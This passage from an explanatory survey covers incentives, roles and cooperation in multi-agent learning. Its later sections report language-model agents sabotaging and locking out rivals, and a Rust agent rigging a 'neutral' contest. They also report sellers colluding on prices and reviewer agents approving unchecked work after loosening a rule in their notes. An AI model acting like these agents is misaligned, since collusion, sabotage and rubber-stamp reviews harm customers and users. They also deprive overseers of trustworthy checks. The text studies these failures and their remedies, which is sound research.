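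*O* is a sample of observations, each given to every agent's policy. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the distance between their means.

For example, three cars steer between −1 (left) and 1 (right), with the same small amount of randomness:

| Observation | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Distances between pairs | Average |
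|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the road | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 |
| Straight road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaged over both observations, the diversity is 0.67.

The measure falls when several agents have the same role. If *n* agents divide equally into *c* roles, each a distance *x* apart, then

$$\text{SND} = x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)}$$

If two roles are a distance of 2 apart, the diversity is 2 for a team of two agents but only 1.33 for a team of four. Lower diversity in a bigger team therefore does not prove that roles have disappeared.

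Agents with a diversity of zero can still do different jobs. Bettini and colleagues had two identical robots carry an off-centre load through a gap. Robots with a shared policy each worked out from their observations which end they were carrying, and they earned as much reward as robots with separate policies. But the separate policies performed better when the researchers added noise to the observations.

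Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to set the diversity directly. Each policy is a shared part $\pi_h$ plus the agent's own deviation $\delta_i$, which the algorithm rescales:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\text{SND}_{\text{target}}}{\text{SND}(\delta)}\,\delta_i(o)$$

If the cars' shared part is 0 and the target is 0.33, the factor is 0.5, and the cars steer −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at the fork. Training still maximises the ordinary reward, so the agents learn where to use the difference they are given.

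In one test, two agents chased a third. Without a diversity target, the chasers reached a diversity of 0.3, simply ran after the third agent and scored slightly better than identical agents. With a target of 0.6, they learned to cut off its escape and almost doubled their reward. In a different task, training improved when the agents were forced to be more alike than they would otherwise have been. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much diversity a task needs, or try several targets.

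### When difference pays

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, relate the value of specialists to how the reward combines the agents' efforts. Each of *N* agents divides one unit of effort among *M* tasks, and $r_{ij}$ is the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*. A function *T* turns the efforts on a task into a score, and a function *U* combines the scores:

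$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The gain from difference is the best reward any team can get minus the best reward a team can get when all its agents divide their effort in the same way.

This gain is zero if spreading a fixed amount of effort evenly among the agents never lowers a task's score, as is the case when the score is a Schur-concave function of their efforts. Any team of specialists can then be replaced by identical agents who each put the specialists' average effort into each task. The total effort on each task stays the same, and no score falls.

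A strictly Schur-convex function, by contrast, gives a higher score when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If the team's reward also rises with every task's score, specialists outperform a uniform team unless every best uniform plan puts all the agents on a single task.

The table shows three rewards for two agents and two tasks:

| Task score | Team reward | One specialist per task | Best uniform team, effort divisible | Best uniform team, one task per agent |
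|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lower of the two scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average effort | Lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Higher of the two scores | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first reward suits a search of two buildings. Specialists do best there because both buildings need searching and one agent is enough for each. The last reward suits moving a heavy object, where specialists achieve nothing because every agent has to push.

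With the middle reward, specialists do better only if agents can't divide their effort. The same is true of the sorting robots if a station's output depends only on the total effort there. Two robots that each give half their effort to each station would also sort 20 parcels an hour. Robots that choose a station by coin toss average 17 because they often end up at the same one.

Amir and colleagues apply the analysis to a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which commanders distribute troops among battlefields. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so specialised commanders have no advantage. If troops from different commanders fought less well together, specialists could win.

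They also compared trained teams whose agents had separate networks with teams that shared one network. In one-step games with divisible effort, separate networks scored 0.504 more than a shared network under the first reward in the table, close to the predicted 0.5, and gained nothing under the second. Under the third reward, with eight agents, eight tasks and one task per agent, they scored 0.75 less on average. Teams with separate networks could in principle have matched the shared network, but they took longer to settle on one task.

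The prediction also held in a game of tag that rewarded two chasers only when they had caught both evaders. In a navigation task, however, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the agents became better able to sense each other. A shared policy could then send them to different goals.

The analysis assumes that agents have equal abilities and that extra effort never hurts. The example of ten robots and two zones violates the second assumption, because an extra robot can lower zone A's total. The analysis also covers only the reward, but the physical environment can force agents to behave differently from each other, as when two robots meet at a narrow doorway.

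### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

A team of language models can specialise even when all the agents start with the same instructions. In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. They built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

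Anthropic compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The threefold difference is misleading because the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while roughly half of the coordinating agents' findings came from elsewhere. Anthropic judges the two methods about equally efficient when counting only flaws in the core directories.

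Both groups found 12 of the same flaws, but the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the other group found, despite using four times as many tokens. Using both kinds of search would have found more flaws than using either alone.

Amir and colleagues' analysis suggests that specialists should do well at this task, because a flaw counts only once, however many agents find it. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of specialising, because the coordinating agents could also choose where to look and read one another's posts. A fairer comparison would let independent agents choose where to look and give them the same number of tokens, but no forum.

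### Assigned roles and learned turns

Anthropic also tested whether assigning roles helps. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another specified the types of team, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, and none ran at a speed suitable for people. Small benefits from better organisation are hard to detect when every result is this poor. But the test shows that job titles couldn't make up for what the agents lacked, which according to Anthropic included taste.

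The choice of model made a bigger difference to how the agents worked together. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed about 900 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of it. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got far more of their changes accepted, largely because each kept to its own files. This division of labour avoided conflicts but did not produce a good game.

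Roles can matter more when agents learn when to use them. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three language-model agents to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. They had already taught one agent to gather wood, one to mine and one to craft. At each turn, every agent bid and the highest bidder acted. To train the bidding, the researchers returned to a contested turn, let the runner-up act instead and reinforced whichever bid led to more reward.

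Late in an episode, the wood gatherer took about 80% of the turns before this training and 45% after it, while the miner's share rose from about 10% to 40%. Over 32 test worlds, the average reward was 41.5 with bidding and 23.8 when the same trained agents acted in a fixed order. This comparison could have favoured bidding, because the agents had trained with it, but a team that trained with a fixed order from the start reached only about 15. Deciding who acts when therefore improved the team's results.

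### Removing, duplicating and swapping agents

A role can be real without being useful, and agents can also divide the labour in pursuit of something their designers did not want. Designers can test a role by changing who holds it and measuring *G* again. With robot 1 at station A and robot 2 at station B, the results would be:

| Change | Total | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | The starting point |
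| Remove robot 1 | 10 | The value of the robot and its role together |
| Replace robot 2 with a copy of robot 1 | 14 | The value of having two different roles |
| Add a copy of robot 1 | 24 | The value of a second robot in the same role |

The simplest way to test whether a role helps is to remove the agent that fills it, but this also leaves the team with one fewer agent. Replacing that agent with a copy of a teammate keeps the team the same size, so the 6 points lost here come entirely from losing the difference between the two agents' behaviour. If the total stays the same or rises, the difference wasn't helping.

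As with lazy agents, a small drop in performance after removing an agent may mean only that a teammate can do the same job. Xu and colleagues found that performance fell less in larger groups when agents dropped out. Letting the remaining agents retrain shows whether they can fill the gap themselves.

Designers can test whether a role comes from an agent's policy by swapping the policies of two agents. Suppose robot 1 usually goes to A and robot 2 to B. If robot 1 goes to B after the swap, the policy determines the role. If it still goes to A, its body or starting position does. When the agents share a network, designers can swap their indexes instead.

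Designers can swap a language-model agent's instructions and its accumulated notes separately. Anthropic's 45 agents all had the same prompt, so their specialisms should depend on their notes and tools. If an agent given a specialist's notes finds the same kinds of flaw at the same rate as the specialist, a replacement could take over the role without repeating the search that led to it.

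## Changing incentives when the agents' interests conflict

Better credit assignment and well-chosen roles help agents that share an objective. But cars from different manufacturers, or trading programs with different owners, have separate rewards, and what raises one agent's reward may lower *G*. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if they all do so. To get agents to cooperate, designers have to change what each agent gains from cooperating.

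### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a table

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with agent 1's reward first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

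Call the four rewards *R* (both cooperate, 3), *P* (both defect, 1), *T* (defect against a cooperator, 4) and *S* (cooperate with a defector, 0). A two-agent game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The third condition means that the agents cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other. Leibo and colleagues call *T* > *R* "greed" and *P* > *S* "fear". The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag.

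These conditions concern only the agents' own rewards. Sellers that keep their prices high also cooperate with one another, at their customers' expense.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Cooperating is a single move in a payoff table, but in most real tasks an agent has to learn a whole policy for it, which may be harder or easier to learn than a selfish one. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained agents in two small video games. In Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent. Firing earned no reward directly, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching prey together.

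Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. When Leibo and colleagues paired cooperative with selfish policies and tabulated the returns, both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the difference could not have been predicted from those returns alone.

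In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested groups of five agents in two games that researchers still use. In Harvest, each apple is worth 1 point, and apples regrow only near other apples. The chance of regrowth at each step is 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain and 0.005 if one remains. The average wait is therefore 20, 50 or 200 steps if the number of nearby apples stays the same. Apples never regrow when none remain nearby, so an agent that picks the last apple in a patch earns 1 point but destroys the patch.

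In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples. The river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so an agent has to clean it before any of them can earn a reward.

To confirm that Harvest and Cleanup were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for instance by removing their ability to clean, and compared the returns. When they then trained ordinary learners, each on its own reward, the agents exhausted the apples in Harvest and left the cleaning to others in Cleanup. These results come from the learning algorithms of 2018, but the incentives in the two games have not changed.

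### Mixing own and team reward

The most direct remedy is to give each agent a stake in the rewards of the others. With *n* agents and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, agent *i* trains on

$$\tilde r_i = (1-w)\,r_i + \frac{w}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 4(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 4 − 2*w*. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 2*w* and defecting yields 1. In both cases, the two choices yield the same amount at *w* = ½. Above that weight, cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

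Larger groups need a larger weight. If cooperating costs an agent *c* and brings the others *b* in total, it pays when

$$w > \frac{nc}{b+(n-1)c}$$

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, the threshold for *w* is 0.5 for two agents and 0.83 for ten. Designers can keep the threshold from rising with team size by adding up the team's rewards instead of averaging them. The threshold is then *c*/*b*, or one third, for any number of agents, but each agent's reward becomes noisier as the team grows because it includes the random variation in more teammates' rewards.

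OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used a weight called team spirit to set how much each agent's reward depended on its teammates' rewards as well as its own. In an early version, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each game used one of four values at random, which the agents received as an input. While debugging, a developer later found by accident that a change to this input won more games but left the agents' reward about the same. Training had not produced this improvement because the reward was an imperfect measure of winning, and no choice of weight corrects that.

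The threshold is a minimum, but raising *w* all the way to 1 can lower the group's reward. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, trained six agents on Cleanup in three teams of two. When all six shared every reward equally, only two of them picked apples. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, four picked apples and the group earned 33% more. This resembles the lazy-agent problem. But Radke tried many combinations of weights, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

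Adding the two rewards together can also make training unstable. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained four bodyguards to protect a person in a crowd. The team earned a reward for protection, and each guard earned one for keeping a suitable distance. Learning was steadier and the results were better when one critic estimated the team's return and another estimated the guard's own. Using two critics mainly makes the estimates easier to learn. The designer must still choose a weight, since following both critics equally amounts to pursuing the sum of the two rewards.

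### Making inequality costly

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their remedy from economics. Each agent loses reward when it earns less than others, which they compare to envy, and when it earns more, which they compare to guilt:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent *i*'s rewards in which older rewards count less, α sets the strength of envy, and β sets the strength of guilt.

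In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 − 4β, so cooperating is better if β is above ¼. Against a defector, cooperating yields −4α and defecting still yields 1. Aversion to inequality above this threshold for β therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

In the Cleanup experiments, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned and the group earned far more. Most of the population needed the guilt term, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the sender, so the group lost much of what it had saved.

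Both terms seem to work by penalising selfishness sooner. Over-picking causes damage hundreds of steps later, but it creates inequality immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra terms, the benefit disappeared.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, later ran Cleanup with four agents, two of which always started near the waste and two near the apples. Agents with inequality aversion failed to learn the task, as did agents trained only on their own rewards.

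### Payments and contracts

Agents can also pay one another. Suppose a contract obliges anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that cooperator *t*. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 4 − *t* instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields *t* instead of the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases if *t* is above 1. This table shows agent 1's reward under three remedies:

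| Agent 1 / agent 2 | No remedy | Mixing, *w* = 0.6 | Inequality aversion, α = 1, β = 0.3 | Contract, *t* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | 1.2 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Defects / defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents have a reason to sign, because each expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it. The payment also destroys nothing, unlike a fine in Harvest. But the contract needs somebody who can tell cooperation from defection and collect the money. This is easy in the table, but in Harvest the contract has to define how many apples are too many.

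In a single round, a payment has to depend on what the receiver does. An unconditional gift would lower the giver's payoff without changing the receiver's choice. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) has agents learn what rewards to offer one another, so nobody needs to set the terms in advance. Fixed terms can also become outdated. If every payoff in the table doubled, the threshold would rise to 2 and a payment of 1.5 would be too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem.

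Kim and Sycara object that payments can hide unfairness. In Cleanup, some agents may do all the cleaning and depend on gifts from the agents that pick the apples. This is paid work if the gifts are money, but the cleaners' owners receive nothing if the gifts are only numbers in the training signal.

### Adjusting the gradients

Designers can also leave the rewards alone and change the direction in which training moves the agents' weights. An agent's own objective and the group's conflict when their gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced a method for such cases called altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA:

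$$\tilde\xi = \xi_c + \lambda\,\big(\xi + H_c^{\top}\xi_c\big)$$

The formula uses losses, which training reduces, instead of rewards. Here $\xi_c$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and ξ contains each agent's gradient of its own loss. $H_c$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how $\xi_c$ changes with the weights. The algorithm chooses the sign of λ so that the adjustment pulls the agents towards a stable fixed point of the group's objective and away from an unstable one.

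The first test of AgA was a game in which two players each put up to 1 into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally between them. AgA averaged a total of 2.90 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.81 for agents that followed the group's gradient and 2.32 for selfish agents. In Cleanup with five agents, AgA scored about 56% more than the next best method. Each AgA step took 2.74 times as long as a step of ordinary selfish learning, although AgA needed far fewer steps in the first game.

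The evidence from Cleanup is weaker than that figure suggests. It comes from only three runs, Li and colleagues chose the size of λ by testing on the same game, and the group objective they gave AgA also rewarded equality. The formula is also awkward because λ multiplies ξ, so a negative λ pushes each agent away from its own reward. AgA learned poorly when Kim and Sycara tried it in their version of Cleanup.

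Their own method removes the part of one gradient that harms the other objective. Suppose an agent's own gradient is (1, 0) and the group's is (−1, 2). If the agent is earning less than the group's average, the update is

$$(1,0) - \frac{-1}{5}\,(-1,2) = (0.8,\ 0.4)$$

This still raises the agent's reward and, if the step is small enough, leaves the group's reward unchanged. If the agent is earning more than average, the algorithm adjusts the group's gradient instead and moves by (0, 2). In Cleanup, agents trained with this method earned about as much as agents trained on the group's reward, and their earnings were more even. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same, fell from 0.558 to 0.223.

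Guaranteeing that neither objective gets worse can stop an agent from learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's policy is just its probability of cooperating, and raising that probability increases the group's reward but lowers the agent's own. Removing the harmful part of an update therefore leaves nothing, and the probability stays at its current value. The method can help only when the policy is flexible enough to allow a change that suits both the agent and the group.

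Equalising rewards can also lower the total. In another of Kim and Sycara's games, one agent is red and the other is green. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Fifteen coins in sixteen are green. If each agent takes only its own colour, the pair earns 1 point per coin, nearly all of it for the green agent. If every coin still gets picked up, equal rewards require the red agent to take about 23% of the green coins, which reduces the total to 0.56 points per coin. This is an improvement only if *G* includes equality.

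### Sharing suggestions

Owners may not want to reveal their agents' rewards. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) have agents exchange suggestions instead. Each agent learns a policy for itself and a preferred policy for each of the others. It sends out the preferred policies as suggestions, and training penalises every agent for departing from the suggestions it receives.

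In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents suggest cooperation, since each gets 3 more when its partner cooperates. Let *p* be an agent's probability of cooperating and *k* the strength of the penalty. In a simplified version with fixed suggestions, the agent maximises

$$-p - 2k(1-p)^2$$

The first term is the cost of cooperating, and the second is the squared distance from the suggestion, summed over both actions. The best choice is *p* = 1 − 1/(4*k*), so the agent cooperates 75% of the time at *k* = 1 and never at *k* = ¼. The agent acts on the information in the suggestion because of the penalty.

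Jin and colleagues tested a two-agent game in which each payoff is 4 less than in the table. The agents learned to cooperate almost every time. Across four environments, including small versions of Harvest and Cleanup, the method did about as well as or better than methods that share value estimates or policies. Performance dropped sharply without the penalty.

The method protects privacy only partly, because agents also send each other their own action probabilities for the states they visited. It also needs a policy network for every pair of agents, so a group of eight needs 64. A suggestion does not directly show how much the sender would gain. This hardly matters in a true social dilemma, where the benefits of cooperation outweigh the losses, but in other settings an agent could give up 5 points so that another gains 1.

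### Who can impose each remedy

| Remedy | Who has to act | If one owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing rewards | Everyone who trains an agent, with access to all rewards | The selfish agent gets 4 and its cooperating partner 0 |
| Guilt | Everyone who trains an agent, and the agents must observe each other's rewards | The guilty agents lose out to the selfish one |
| Envy with fines | The trainer of a single agent, if the environment allows fines | The others can still fine the selfish agent |
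| Contracts | An authority that can check actions and enforce payment | The outsider free-rides unless the authority can exclude it |
| Adjusting gradients | Everyone who trains an agent, and for AgA usually a joint training run | The others' training does not restrain it |
| Suggestions | Everyone who trains an agent, under an agreed protocol | It can ignore suggestions or send misleading ones |

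A company that owns all the agents can use any of these methods, and mixing rewards is the simplest to try first. When the agents have different owners, only fines and contracts can affect an agent whose owner has not agreed to change its training, and both need support from whoever runs the environment.

### Agents that learn their own bonuses

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, November 2025) tested whether each agent could work out a suitable reward alone. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each had a second, small network that added a learned bonus to its reward, based only on what that agent could observe.

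| Training | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with learned bonus | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent, without it | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Central critic | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The learned bonus made no significant difference. Akella concludes that decentralised reward learning faces fundamental limits, but the experiment supports a much narrower claim because it used one design, one task and three random seeds. The agents also had a common goal, so the result is weak evidence about social dilemmas. The bonus network and the policy were trained together on each agent's own experience, and the bonus had no obvious link to the group's success, although any agent-designed reward needs one.

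The large gap in favour of the central critic is also hard to interpret. The task's basic reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so it cannot exceed zero. All the agents received extra points for covering or approaching landmarks, and the score of 1.92 must include some of these. The centrally trained team covered the fewest landmarks, so it may have learned to collect the points for approaching them. Akella instead interprets its behaviour as sophisticated positioning. Counting covered landmarks and collisions separately from the bonuses would help settle the question.

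### A flooded job queue

Teams of language-model agents face the same dilemmas, although instructions often replace the reward. In Anthropic's experiment with a queue for limited computing capacity, agents that had no other way to coordinate set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, these programs made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

This is a commons problem like Harvest. Each agent improves its own chances by asking more often, and an agent that holds back only helps the others. The same incentive leads too many of the ten robots to enter zone A.

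Operators who cannot retrain a model can still change the rules of the queue. If one request in 20,500 succeeds, charging a ten-thousandth of a job's value per request would cost an agent about twice what the average request brings in. The fee would deter only agents that take costs into account. A queue that keeps each agent's place and ignores repeated requests would remove the reason to ask again. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

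### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another of its experiments, Anthropic instructed three copies of the same model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. None knew about the others at first. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. The models differed in how the conflict ended:

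| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without any settlement, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force at first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after one agent had already won by force |

Harm can occur before a truce. In many of the episodes that ended in one, the agents apologised, removed what they had used against each other and asked a person to decide. Anthropic also found that more capable models were not always better at making peace, since the Mythos models often locked out their rivals first.

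Changing the incentives could have reduced the fighting but could not have satisfied all three instructions, because the program could end up in only one language. The operator has to find such a conflict before the agents start, or name somebody who will settle it. Otherwise the agents may settle it themselves, as they did in several Mythos 5 episodes by holding a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set.

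## When the group pursues something its designers did not want

The agents that Anthropic told to translate one program into three languages failed because they fought each other. Other groups cooperate well, but on something their designers did not want.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described the results in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. At each time step, every hider gained a point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. They had to stand still at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

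| Stage | Team that changed its play | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | Hiders | Build a shelter out of boxes |
| 3 | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| 4 | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before the seekers can move |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock all the spare boxes as well |

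The hiders began building shelters after about 25 million games, and the seekers began riding boxes after about 380 million. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the agents kept searching long after they would have had reason to stop against a fixed opponent. Teammates also cooperated, as when hiders in one version of the game passed boxes to each other to block the doors in time.

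Agents could ride boxes because of an oversight that let an agent holding a box move itself and the box together, even while standing on top of it. The agents found other faults in the simulated physics. Some hiders pushed the ramps out through the arena's walls, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes ran away with a box for the rest of the game.

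All of these moves raised the reward as written. The designers had assumed that the simulation would prevent them, and the reward did not penalize them. In a game this is harmless, and the designers can correct the physics or add a penalty once they have seen the moves.

### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic put three to eight language-model agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

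Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other because a seller that undercuts the others can end up worse off. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per item, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 499 that round, 374 more than before. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody earns anything from then on, and after three rounds the seller has lost more than it gained.

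More generally, let *n* be the number of sellers and γ the discount factor. With a total profit of 1 per round to share, keeping the price high earns 1/*n* every round, while undercutting earns almost 1, once. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ \ge\ 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A public list of prices is all the sellers need, because each can see immediately when another has undercut them.

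Sellers that compete fiercely also end up with the same price, just above the wholesale cost, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. An operator has to look at the profit margin as well. The agents may also have matched prices partly because they ran similar models. Mixing different models would weaken that cause but leave the incentive to collude in place.

The agents followed their instructions. The outcome is a failure only if the group objective includes the customers, and a designer who rewards each seller for its own profit has left the customers out.

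### Why approving unchecked work pays

Agents can also start to collude without anyone making an offer. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work over ten rounds, using a game from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each round, both agents complete a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accept or reject the other's answer. They may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and, under the rule, both agents must reject.

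The scoring favours the opposite. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the answer was actually correct. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent's answer is correct. Without the log, an agent expects 10*p* points from accepting and 10(1 − *p*) from rejecting, so accepting pays more if

$$10p > 10(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \tfrac12$$

The agents in this game were right about 87% of the time, so accepting work without seeing it earned 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for following the rule.

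A natural repair is to penalise agents for accepting wrong answers. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the answer is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and 1. Accepting without the log then still pays if

$$p-(1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p)-p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

| Share of answers that are correct | Penalty λ needed to stop blind approval |
|---|---|
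| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

Designers have to increase the penalty as the agents improve, because a penalty set for today's agents will be too small for better ones.

None of the agents accepted without the log in the first round. Their weights were frozen, but after each round they wrote a private note about the result and reread it later. In the earlier study's published runs, 98 of 100 agents using Qwen3.6 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting the next time in 63.8% of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

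On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, the share of rounds in which both agents colluded by approving unchecked work ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Greater capability did not prevent collusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still colluded in 82% of rounds.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this, since neither agent proposes a bargain and accepting everything predicts the truth better than following the rule does. The people harmed are those who rely on the reviews, because an approval that an agent gives regardless of the evidence contains no information. The game also forces the conflict by offering only two verdicts. A third option, "could not check", would let an agent answer honestly without giving a wrong verdict.

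### Rewarding reviewers for evidence

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, answer correct | 1 | −1 |
| Log received, answer wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Under the new score, rejecting is better for every value of *p* without the log. A correct judgement made with the log earns more than refusing to check, so an agent cannot do best by rejecting everything. Only the training algorithm used the new score, and the agents still saw the original one while they played.

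The training also rewards each step according to the result it affects. For instance, a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Steps that solve the agent's own task get 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. After four training updates, agents trained without this last reward solved 80.8% of their tasks, while agents trained with it solved 86.7%. Training only the reviewer had made the worker worse because both used the same weights.

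After the full training, both agents approved unchecked work in 1.0% of rounds, down from 65.0%, and they solved about as many tasks as before. A trained agent also mostly followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained partner still did so in 69.0% of its own, so pairing it with a trained agent did not fix its behaviour.

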